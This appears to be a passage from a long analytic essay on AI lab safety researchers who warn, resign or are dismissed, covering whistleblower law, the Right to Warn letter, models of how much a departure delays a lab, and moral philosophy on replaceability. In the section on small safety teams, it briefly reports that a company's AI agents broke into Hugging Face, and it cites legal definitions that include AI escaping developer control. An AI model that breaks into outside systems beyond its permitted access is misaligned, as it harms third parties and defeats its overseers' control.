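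OpenAI and the researchers could both be partly right. A conscientious employee can break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone who has become inconvenient. Safety staff are especially exposed to this because they deal with outside evaluators more often than an engineer working on a chatbot's speed does. An independent lawyer with access to the messages and the company's files could probably establish which rules the researchers broke, if any, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by others.

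Their former colleagues don't know which conduct led to the dismissals, so the safe course is to avoid anything that might have, including conversations that OpenAI would be happy for them to have. The three researchers asked the company to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

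An earlier dismissal at OpenAI led to a similar dispute. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the company fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Including her and Aschenbrenner, OpenAI has cited misconduct in dismissing at least five people who worked on safety. That is too few to show a policy of retaliation, but enough to make a cautious employee wonder who might be dismissed next.

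### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees in June 2024, called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was an attempt to settle such disputes before they arose. Its 13 signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Neel Nanda. Three eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it concentrates on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

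1. Not to forbid criticism of the company over risks, or to punish it by withholding vested pay or shares.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

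OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the first request by dropping or restricting their non-disparagement terms. In response to the second, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic committed to a process for anonymous reports that it was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. These channels go to people inside the company, but the letter had also asked for one that reached regulators and an independent body.

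Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have adopted the four requests as a set, although large companies generally have some procedure for complaints. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can't easily judge the other companies' promises without seeing the terms.

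Labs often endorse the third request in principle. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate about safety and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The October dispute shows why the condition about trade secrets matters. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can support open criticism and still punish a researcher for sharing almost any informative example.

No frontier lab appears to have accepted the fourth request. Companies can reasonably object that an employee could publish valuable secrets and then claim that every other process had failed. The signatories conceded that staff should not release confidential information needlessly while a good anonymous process exists. A workable version would probably need a deadline for the company to deal with a complaint, and someone independent to decide whether it had done so.

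### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. A researcher who raises concerns is therefore protected only if a specific law covers the researcher, the information they share and the people they share it with. Two sets of rules written with AI in mind are in force, and a third is still a bill.

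| Rules | Who they cover | Which disclosures count | Is a lawful but dangerous decision covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier lab employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Yes, if it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
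| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Reports of breaches, made internally or to authorities, and to the public under certain conditions | Usually only if it breaches the rules or defeats their purpose |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Reports to managers, federal regulators, the attorney general or Congress | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

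SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly. A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A covered employee can also report a breach of the act, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

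The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring might well qualify, if managing such risks was part of their job and they reasonably believed the danger was that serious. Korbak's job would probably qualify too, but SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR or to journalists. A researcher could therefore be protected when reporting a concern to the attorney general but not when sending the same report to the evaluator best able to understand it.

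If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This gives the employee a substantial advantage in court, because motives are hard to prove. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and report these disclosures to directors and officers at least quarterly. This made part of the Right to Warn letter's second request compulsory in California within two years of the letter's publication. Staff outside SB 53's narrow group are still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations.

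The European rules allow disclosure to a wider audience. People may go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within a set time, usually three months, or immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless decision may break the law.

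A researcher in San Francisco would find it hard to use European employment protection against an American employer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps somewhat, because companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. British law covers DeepMind's staff in London and has protected some reports of danger to health or safety since the 1990s, even when nobody has broken the law.

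Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching one. The bill would cover the whole country and protect capability researchers as well as safety staff. A dismissed employee could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027. Even this bill wouldn't have protected Coxon's thread, since it covers reports to officials and managers rather than to the public.

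Lab employees could gain another form of protection if their lab sold shares to the public. American securities law protects any employee of a listed company who reports suspected fraud against shareholders. If a listed lab told investors that it monitored its models closely and an employee knew it did not, the employee could report the misleading statement to the regulator without proving that the models were dangerous.

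### How often companies punish whistleblowers

The best-known figures come from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees brought 17 per cent to light, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result.

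A researcher who objects to a manager does not necessarily have an 82 per cent chance of suffering for it. The economists studied major frauds that became public, often after somebody had failed to get the problem fixed quietly, so an employee whose manager listened would not appear in their data. The figure is a better guide to what happens when someone publicly accuses a large company of serious wrongdoing and the accusation holds up. It also relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts of why they suffered.

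Speaking up is easier for lab researchers than for those employees in some ways and harder in others. A researcher can usually find another well-paid job more easily than an accountant known for exposing employers. But fraud is plainly illegal, while a lab that releases a dangerous model may have broken no law, and the researcher may never be able to prove the danger was real.

Dyck and colleagues also found that money encourages people to speak. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. This often applies in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, against 14 per cent elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Still, a lab employee with millions in unvested shares has a strong financial reason to keep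 quiet, and SB 53 offers no reward for speaking up.

### What ten people could do at a lab in a hurry

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a few worried employees could achieve at a company that is rushing and has little interest in their concerns. The optimists imagine about 10 such employees among 1,000 researchers. These employees would concentrate on measures that demand little of their colleagues, such as monitoring how people inside the company use its models, using those models for safety research, or training one to give executives better forecasts and advice. Their share of the staff would entitle them to about 1 per cent of the company's computing power. Some optimists hope for 3 per cent, because colleagues with no interest in safety might want several of these projects too.

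Critics reply that almost any useful change disrupts other people's work, and that an engineer who has finally got a system working has good reason to refuse a change that might break it. The critics also doubt that ten ordinary safety researchers would have the political skill to get their way, although ten carefully chosen ones might. One critic thought 0.3 per cent of the computing power was more realistic, but conceded that this would be enough for some useful work.

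OpenAI's record supports the critics on resources. In 2023 it promised its superalignment team, since disbanded, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5 per cent of the 2023 total each year. If the company's total tripled annually, that yearly amount would be 1.7 per cent of the total after one year and under 0.6 per cent after two. Former employees said the team received less than OpenAI had promised. If a company that had publicly promised a large share was so reluctant to provide it, one that treats safety as a nuisance seems unlikely to give ten people 3 per cent.

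Monitoring is the optimists' best example, because software can often review a model's actions afterwards without slowing anyone down. But even a measure that takes fairly little work needs a manager who will give it an engineer's time. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives were also asking about monitoring, and were reportedly told that the tests had to move fast.

Their request probably became much easier to grant once the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A small group inside a lab may therefore do the most good by having a working monitor or a finished test ready when executives suddenly want one. This requires staying through long periods of losing arguments, and some people who left labs over safety found the work too unpleasant to stay. This approach also assumes that the company can recover from the first serious accident.

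## How much does a lab lose when one researcher leaves?

When a researcher tires of losing arguments and resigns, the lab loses their work. Colleagues who call resigning futile usually assume that the lab would soon make up the loss. Leaving aside any publicity from the resignation, the size of the loss can largely be calculated.

Suppose a researcher is responsible for a share s of the lab's progress. The lab takes t months to replace them, and the replacement is q times as productive as they were. Over a period of T months, the departure sets the whole lab back by:

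delay = s × [t + (1 − q)(T − t)]

During the first t months, the lab loses all the work the researcher would have done. For the remaining T − t months, it loses only the difference between what the researcher would have done and what the replacement does. Multiplying the total lost months of one person's work by s gives the lab's delay.

In a lab of 1,000 equally productive researchers, each contributes 0.1 per cent of the lab's progress. If one leaves and the lab needs 3 months to find a replacement who is 90 per cent as productive, then over two years it loses 3 months of that person's work plus a tenth of the next 21 months' work, or 5.1 months. At 0.1 per cent of the lab's progress, that is about four hours of the whole lab's work. The table compares this case with that of a leading researcher who is much harder to replace.

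| | Ordinary researcher | Leading researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of progress (s) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Months to replace (t) | 3 | 6 |
| Replacement's relative productivity (q) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Delay over 24 months | 0.0051 months (about 4 hours) | 0.228 months (about 7 days) |
| Delay if the lab never replaced them | 0.024 months (about 18 hours) | 0.48 months (about 15 days) |

All these inputs are invented. A lab would struggle to measure the real ones, because two people who rescue a training run together can each reasonably claim most of the credit. But the bottom row shows that replaceability matters less than people tend to assume. Even if nobody could replace the ordinary researcher, the lab would lose less than a day in two years, mainly because the lab is large.

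The formula also leaves out bottlenecks. At a lab short of computing power, colleagues can use the leaver's chips for their own next-best experiments, so the true delay may be shorter. The delay may be much longer if only the leaver can fix a fault that is holding up a major training run. If 1,000 people wait a week for that repair, the lab loses a week, however small the leaver's usual share of the work. The formula also assumes that colleagues are equally productive after the departure, although they may have relied on knowledge only the leaver had.

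### What colleagues lose

Economists have studied deaths and political dismissals to estimate how much losing a researcher hurts colleagues, because these events usually have little to do with how well a team was working. Ordinary resignations are poor evidence because people often leave teams that are already in trouble.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It compared more than 5,000 of their coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had lived. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to make a similar comparison for more typical inventors. It matched each of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications,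 then followed both groups' co-inventors.

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) studies the scientists who remained in German universities after the Nazi law of April 1933 expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars. Within two years, the government had dismissed about 14 per cent of physicists, 13 per cent of chemists and 18 per cent of mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare the scientists who remained in each.

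| Study | People lost | Effect on collaborators | Effect on other colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Eminent life scientists | 5–8% less published work, adjusted for quality, with no recovery | Not measured |
| Jaravel and colleagues | Inventors of all levels | After eight years, 15% fewer patents (weighted by citations) and 4% lower earnings | No fall, and slightly more patents |
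| Waldinger | Dismissed scientists | Losing one coauthor of average quality cut output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry | No fall within the department |

The most reassuring result for a lab is in the last column. People who only shared an employer or a department with the missing person did not become less productive. Waldinger (2012), the published version of the German study, found this even in departments that lost very high-quality scientists. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that coworkers may even have gained a little because a death opened up promotions and resources. If labs work the same way, a resignation would reduce the output of a few close collaborators and leave the output of thousands of other employees unaffected.

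The figures for collaborators are closer than they look. In Jaravel and colleagues' study, the loss grew steadily and reached 15 per cent after eight years. The average loss over all the years they observed after a death was about 9 per cent, close to the figure for eminent scientists.

The two groups lost different things, though. The average coauthor of an eminent scientist had published 88 articles, fewer than three of them with that scientist, and their last joint article came about nine years before the death. Most therefore lost a source of ideas rather than a working partner, and those who worked on the most similar topics suffered most. In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) studied 63 unexpected deaths and likewise found that high-quality output fell clearly only among coauthors who were intellectually close to the person who had died.

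The inventors who died, by contrast, had worked on more than half of their average surviving co-inventor's patents. Most of the loss came from inventions the pair could no longer make together, and the loss was larger when they had collaborated for longer and more recently. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that partners gradually learn how to work with each other and have to start again with somebody new.

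Waldinger's figures are probably also larger because they cover more recent collaborations. Only people who had published with a dismissed scientist in the previous four years lost output, whereas Azoulay and colleagues counted anyone who had ever been a coauthor. German universities were also slow to fill most of the vacant posts, so the remaining scientists had fewer potential new collaborators.

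These losses would lengthen the delays in the first table, but only by hours or days. If the ordinary researcher had five close collaborators, each also responsible for 0.1 per cent of the lab's progress, and each became 5 per cent less productive for two years, the delay would double from about four hours to eight. If the leading researcher had 20 collaborators who each contributed 0.2 per cent and lost 8 per cent of their output over the same period, the delay would grow from seven days to a little over nine.

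Deaths are an imperfect comparison because a researcher who resigns can hand over their notes and answer questions, at least until they join a competitor. The losses to eminent scientists' coauthors also built up gradually and became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, which is a long time at a company that releases several models a year. But Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect appeared faster in technologies where inventions take less time, so it might show up sooner at a lab than at a medical school.

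If partners learn to work together gradually, a lab should lose less when a recent recruit leaves than when a long-serving researcher does. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his colleagues there had probably not come to depend on him much, though his colleagues at OpenAI may have lost more when he moved.

A very influential researcher can also hold others back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined what happened to the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published much less in those fields, but other people published 8.6 per cent more. These other authors were often outsiders to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A lab that lost its most respected researcher might likewise try ideas that person had dismissed. Nobody seems to have tested this inside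 a company, where a new manager may impose a different favourite idea.

### What pay offers reveal

AI companies evidently value some individuals very highly. In 2025, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and very strong share performance, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He turned it down, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced his departure on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned.

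Google had paid even more for Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2024, a licensing deal with his start-up, Character.AI, brought him back to Google for about $2.7 billion (凤凰网, *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？*, 2026). That price also covered part of his team (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Shazeer left for OpenAI about 20 months later.

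It could make sense for a company to pay a billion dollars for a researcher whose departure would delay it by only a week. Suppose the company expects a place at the frontier to be worth $100 billion a year. A week's delay would then cost it about $1.9 billion, and even the four-hour delay from losing an ordinary researcher would cost more than $40 million.

Some of the money probably has little to do with the researcher's work. A company may pay to keep someone away from a rival, or to persuade investors and other recruits that it is serious. The largest offers also went to a handful of people, so they are poor evidence of what a lab would lose if an ordinary engineer resigned. Pay for leading specialists in China reached 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is a tiny fraction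 of Meta's offer to Tulloch.

Investors seemed to think that losing stars was serious. Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who joined Anthropic, left Google in the same month. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, then fell 5.08 per cent in a day, wiping out about $225 billion, as Kim (2026) reported in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*. The investment site Rallies noted that a 10 per cent drop in SpaceX shares that day might also have contributed, since Alphabet owned nearly 5 per cent of the company. But SpaceX would have had to be worth about $45 trillion for the stake to account for the whole loss, so it can't directly explain much of it. Investors may have been reacting less to the loss of two people's work than to what their departures suggested about the state of Google's lab.

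### Did the departures slow Google down?

Google's experience in summer 2026 suggests, but does not prove, that top researchers are hard to replace. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left that month with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro and began promoting Gemini 4 instead, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

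The timing suggests that the departures alone did not cause Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay. The model was already months behind by 23 July, only about five weeks after Shazeer announced that he was leaving and before Dean had gone. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* summarises a Bloomberg account that attributes the delay to weak coding ability, layers of management and overlapping projects. Current and former employees also told Axios that poor morale had contributed (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026), though The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026) reports that Google disputed this.

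Researchers may also have left partly because Google was falling behind, in which case the delay helped cause the departures. Google also kept releasing models, with Fortune counting four in its smaller, faster Flash range between May and early September. The episode is consistent with the departures having delayed Google by several weeks or hardly at all.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, lost main contributors on its first language model, its V3 model and its R1 reasoning model to larger companies, but it still produced V4. The V4 technical report lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers among them as having left, according to 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's biggest risk was failing to keep its team stable, and that money and other resources were easy to obtain by comparison. The company survived those ten departures, but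 he may still be right to worry about losing a whole team. V4 might also have been better, or finished earlier, if the ten had stayed.

### When AI does more of the work

AI systems now write much of the code at frontier labs and do some of the research, which could make each person easier to replace. Most staff in Anthropic's poll expected AI to be capable of at least 80 per cent of their work by 2030. If AI could do 80 per cent of an ordinary researcher's work just as well after they left, the lab would lose only the remaining 20 per cent, and the four-hour delay would shrink to about 45 minutes.

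That calculation assumes the researcher would have kept working the same way. Someone who now spends four days a week writing code and one day choosing experiments might spend all five choosing experiments and leave the coding to AI agents. If all their colleagues did the same, the lab would move faster, but each person's share of its progress would stay the same. A departure would still set the lab back about four hours, but the lab would get more done in those four hours than it does now.

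The effect of AI probably differs between researchers. An engineer whose main skill is turning other people's ideas into working code is at more risk of being replaced than someone unusually good at choosing which ideas to try. Someone who chooses experiments well can now direct the work of hundreds of agents, and so may account for a larger share of the lab's progress. Agents also need chips, so a lab short of computing power could give a departing researcher's allocation to agents and get some of the work done without hiring anyone.

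Evidence from the job market is ambiguous. High offers suggest that companies still see the best researchers as scarce, but a company that expected AI to take over research in three years might also pay more for people now, while it could still gain an early lead. Recruiters in China told the outlet Tech Planet that fewer teams were pretraining their own models and that only about a dozen companies could sustain the expense, according to ChinaTechNews. Specialists there were moving into start-ups and applications. This shift could make a pretraining researcher less valuable to most Chinese companies but more valuable to the few that continue pretraining.

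### Where the leaver goes

Someone who fears what a lab is building would welcome a delay to its models, but not to its safety work. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers, each responsible for 2 per cent of its safety progress. If one leaves and the lab takes six months to find a replacement who is 70 per cent as productive, its safety work falls a week behind while its models improve at the usual speed. About 45 ordinary capability researchers would have to leave to delay the models by a week. If the lab never filled the safety post, its safety work would fall about 15 days behind.

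A safety researcher's departure does less damage if they continue the same work elsewhere, such as at a government institute, though perhaps with less access to unreleased models. It might even be useful if their work had mainly helped the lab look responsible. But a safety researcher who hopes to reduce the danger by leaving should assume by default that leaving will increase it a little.

Capability researchers who leave one lab often join another, which shifts capability between companies but removes almost none from the industry. Two members of Google's Gemini team, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic in June 2026. Business Insider, as cited by 凤凰网, explained the moves from Google by saying that shares in a company about to go public have more room to rise than shares in one already worth over $4 trillion. In August, Barret Zoph left OpenAI for Google, and Luke Metz left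 it for Meta. Of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's Seed team over a year, about 30 joined Tencent.

They might even speed it up. In the earlier example, the ordinary researcher's old lab loses four hours over two years, while a rival that could not otherwise have filled the post gains up to 18 hours. A move from the leading lab to one close behind could also shorten the leader's advantage, making it harder for the leader to pause.

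A researcher who leaves the industry may slow it by more than their own lab's loss suggests. If the lab replaces them by hiring from a competitor, the competitor then has a vacancy to fill. This continues until a company hires someone new to frontier AI or leaves the post empty. When the chain ends with a newcomer, the industry loses the difference between what the leaver and the newcomer would contribute, and the newcomer may be much less experienced than the leaver's direct replacement.

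Researchers who start a company can have a far larger effect, in either direction, because they can raise money that might not otherwise have gone into AI research and use it to hire more people. After Lin Junyang left Alibaba, where he had led the Qwen models, investors valued his new company at $2 billion before it had a product or a public name, 万 reported. Google planned to invest in Dean's company and supply it with computing power, so it expected to have a financial interest in work it had failed to keep in-house.

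Anthropic's founding is the most important example. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021 with colleagues, several of whom had helped build OpenAI's GPT-3. Their departure must have slowed OpenAI somewhat, but it still released ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2026, according to 万, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation and commercial success.

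If Anthropic's founders had gone to universities instead, OpenAI would have lost roughly the same amount of work but would not have faced Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic's influence on other labs' safety policies and its part in the AI race both came from what the founders built after leaving, and both were probably much larger than OpenAI's loss from their resignations.

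## If one departure changes little, is there still a reason to leave?

Most researchers who resign will not start a company like Anthropic, and an ordinary resignation may set the lab back by only a few hours. Whether these researchers still have a reason to leave is partly an ethical question, and philosophers have argued about a very similar case for more than fifty years.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a young chemist who can't find a job. George's health is poor, and the strain of his wife working to support the family is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job will go to another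 young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He admits that he made the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

George is replaceable, and his replacement would be worse. The second point is the race argument applied to one person instead of a company.

### What George would give up

Williams used the case to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly.

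Williams thought this was the wrong answer. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he could have prevented his rival from doing as for what he does himself. Other people's plans then determine how George must live. He has to spend his working life on something he opposes because a zealous stranger wants the job. Williams's point about integrity was that people's actions come from the commitments around which they have built their lives. He thought it absurd to demand that George set his commitments aside whenever doing so would produce a better outcome.

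A utilitarian might reply that George is being squeamish at other people's expense. Williams answered that this persuades only someone who already thinks like a utilitarian. George regards his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, not as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his family's comfort, so calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

Integrity doesn't always outweigh consequences, though. In Williams's other case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams suspected that utilitarians were probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was obvious. A worried researcher who accepts Williams's verdicts on both cases still has to decide which case is more like their own. Jim knows exactly who will die if he refuses, but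 nobody at a lab can be that certain about what their resignation would do.

Integrity can also give researchers a reason to stay. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, never wanted to work on weapons, but someone who joined a lab to make AI safe may still be serving that aim there. Joseph Rotblat's reason for working on the atomic bomb disappeared when Germany gave up its own bomb project. The integrity objection to staying applies most directly to someone who no longer believes in the work and stays only because somebody else would do it.

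### "Someone else will do it"

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He noticed that it would justify almost anything, even torture or contract killing, because someone else will always be willing to do the job. Few people would accept it from a torturer, but it is hard to refute if only outcomes matter.

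Glover separated acts that make no difference from acts that make a difference too small to notice. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal a bowl of 100 beans from one of 100 villagers. A week later, some of the bandits have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts as a fraction of the total, so if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

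This doesn't settle George's case, because if he refuses, his rival will do the work. Glover therefore considered the side effects of George's choice. George might find more useful research, whereas the rival would probably not choose work for its usefulness. If colleagues respect George, his refusal could slightly lower the standing of weapons research, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and deliberately work slowly, but years of deception might damage his character and self-respect.

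Glover conceded that, even after counting side effects, a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Few people at frontier labs are in that position, since they can usually find other well-paid work. Side effects should therefore give most of them a stronger reason to leave than George had.

He also thought it helped little to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a fair version of this question must include everything that affects the outcome. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change.

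### Wrong together

Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers creates a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, or 800 million expected deaths. Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons* why it is a mistake to divide that total among the researchers and hold each responsible for 800,000 expected deaths.

In one of Parfit's examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five join the rescue and share the credit equally, each seems to save 20 lives, which is better than saving ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so by joining them the fifth person saves no one and lets ten people die. Parfit concluded that we should compare what happens if someone acts with what happens if they don't. By that test, a perfectly replaceable researcher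 adds no expected deaths by staying, but a perfectly replaceable safety researcher also prevents none and might do more good elsewhere.

Parfit nevertheless thought an act could be wrong even if it made no difference. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shooter changes whether the victim dies. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit thought each acts wrongly because together they kill the victim.

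Parfit extended this to effects nobody can perceive. He imagined 1,000 torturers, each with a different victim. At first, each torturer turns the switch on his own victim's machine 1,000 times, causing severe pain. Later, each presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers were acting just as wrongly as before. He was inclined to believe that pain could get worse by an amount too small to notice. But he preferred to explain the wrong by what the torturers do together, because people who reject imperceptible pain can accept that explanation too.

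A lab's staff also produce something together that no single member could, but they can be replaced, which complicates the comparison with the gunmen. Both gunmen fire, whereas a replacement starts work only if the researcher leaves. Parfit defined the group that does a harm as the smallest group that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. If a lab could refill every post, even a complete walkout wouldn't prevent the harm, and the group would have to include applicants who haven't yet done anything. In practice, a lab that can easily replace any one researcher probably can't replace all 1,000 at once. The staff can therefore be responsible together for work that would continue unchanged if any one of them left.

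### The fiftieth resignation

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan tried to explain why such acts are wrong without appealing to groups. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but one in 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one death, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately.

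We can treat a lab in the same way. Suppose it will change course only if 50 people leave. One person's departure matters only if exactly 49 others go, so its expected value is:

expected value = P(exactly 49 others leave) × value of the change

Suppose the lab has 1,000 researchers, and each of the other 999 leaves with probability p, independently of the rest. Then:

P(exactly 49 others leave) = [999! ÷ (49! × 950!)] × p⁴⁹ × (1 − p)⁹⁵⁰

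If the change of course would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8,000, it would save a million lives in expectation.

| Chance that each colleague leaves | Average number who leave | Chance that exactly 49 leave | Expected lives saved by one more departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 5.8% | About 58,000 |
| 4% | 40 | 2.2% | About 22,000 |
| 2% | 20 | 1 in 81 million | About 0.01 |

These inputs are invented, but they show how much the value of a departure depends on colleagues. It is millions of times higher when about 50 of them are likely to leave than when only about 20 are. Colleagues also influence one another, as in Granovetter's threshold model, so an early resignation could matter by making later ones more likely.

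Uncertainty about the threshold can matter just as much. Suppose the researcher knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 200. As long as fewer than 200 colleagues leave, one more departure has a 1 in 200 chance of being decisive, so it saves 5,000 lives in expectation. A researcher who expects 20 colleagues to leave has a strong reason to join them if the threshold is unknown, but almost none if it is known to be 50. Kagan allowed for this by applying his 1 in 25 figure only "absent any special information to the contrary".

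The researcher must also subtract any harm that leaving does. If a less careful replacement would raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, more than the 5,000 in the last example. And if the lab fills every vacancy, departures can change what it does only if managers respond to the resignations themselves, rather than to a shortage of staff.

### Buffers and tiny differences

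Budolfson objects that people often do have special information. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers can absorb small changes in demand before a farm raises fewer chickens. With these buffers, one shopper may be so unlikely to affect production that the expected effect of a purchase is far below the average effect. A lab with many good applicants also has a buffer, and may absorb the first twenty resignations without changing anything.

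Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, replies that a large enough buffer makes a group's action as ineffective as an individual's. If only twenty people could ever be persuaded to leave and the lab can absorb twenty departures, their leaving together would not change its course either. The reply is less convincing if 200 people would be willing to leave together, but each reasonably expects the others to stay. The group then has a strong reason to leave even though each member has almost no reason to leave alone.

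Parfit argued that people facing this kind of problem should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to act. A researcher with 49 sympathetic colleagues should therefore probably talk to them before resigning alone.

Budolfson also objects that, although better calculations may show that a vote or purchase often matters, the same calculations show that it sometimes has almost no chance of mattering. Anyone who thinks the act would still be wrong in those cases can't explain why by its expected consequences. A consequentialist can reply that it wouldn't be wrong, and new information about supply chains or hiring won't settle that disagreement.

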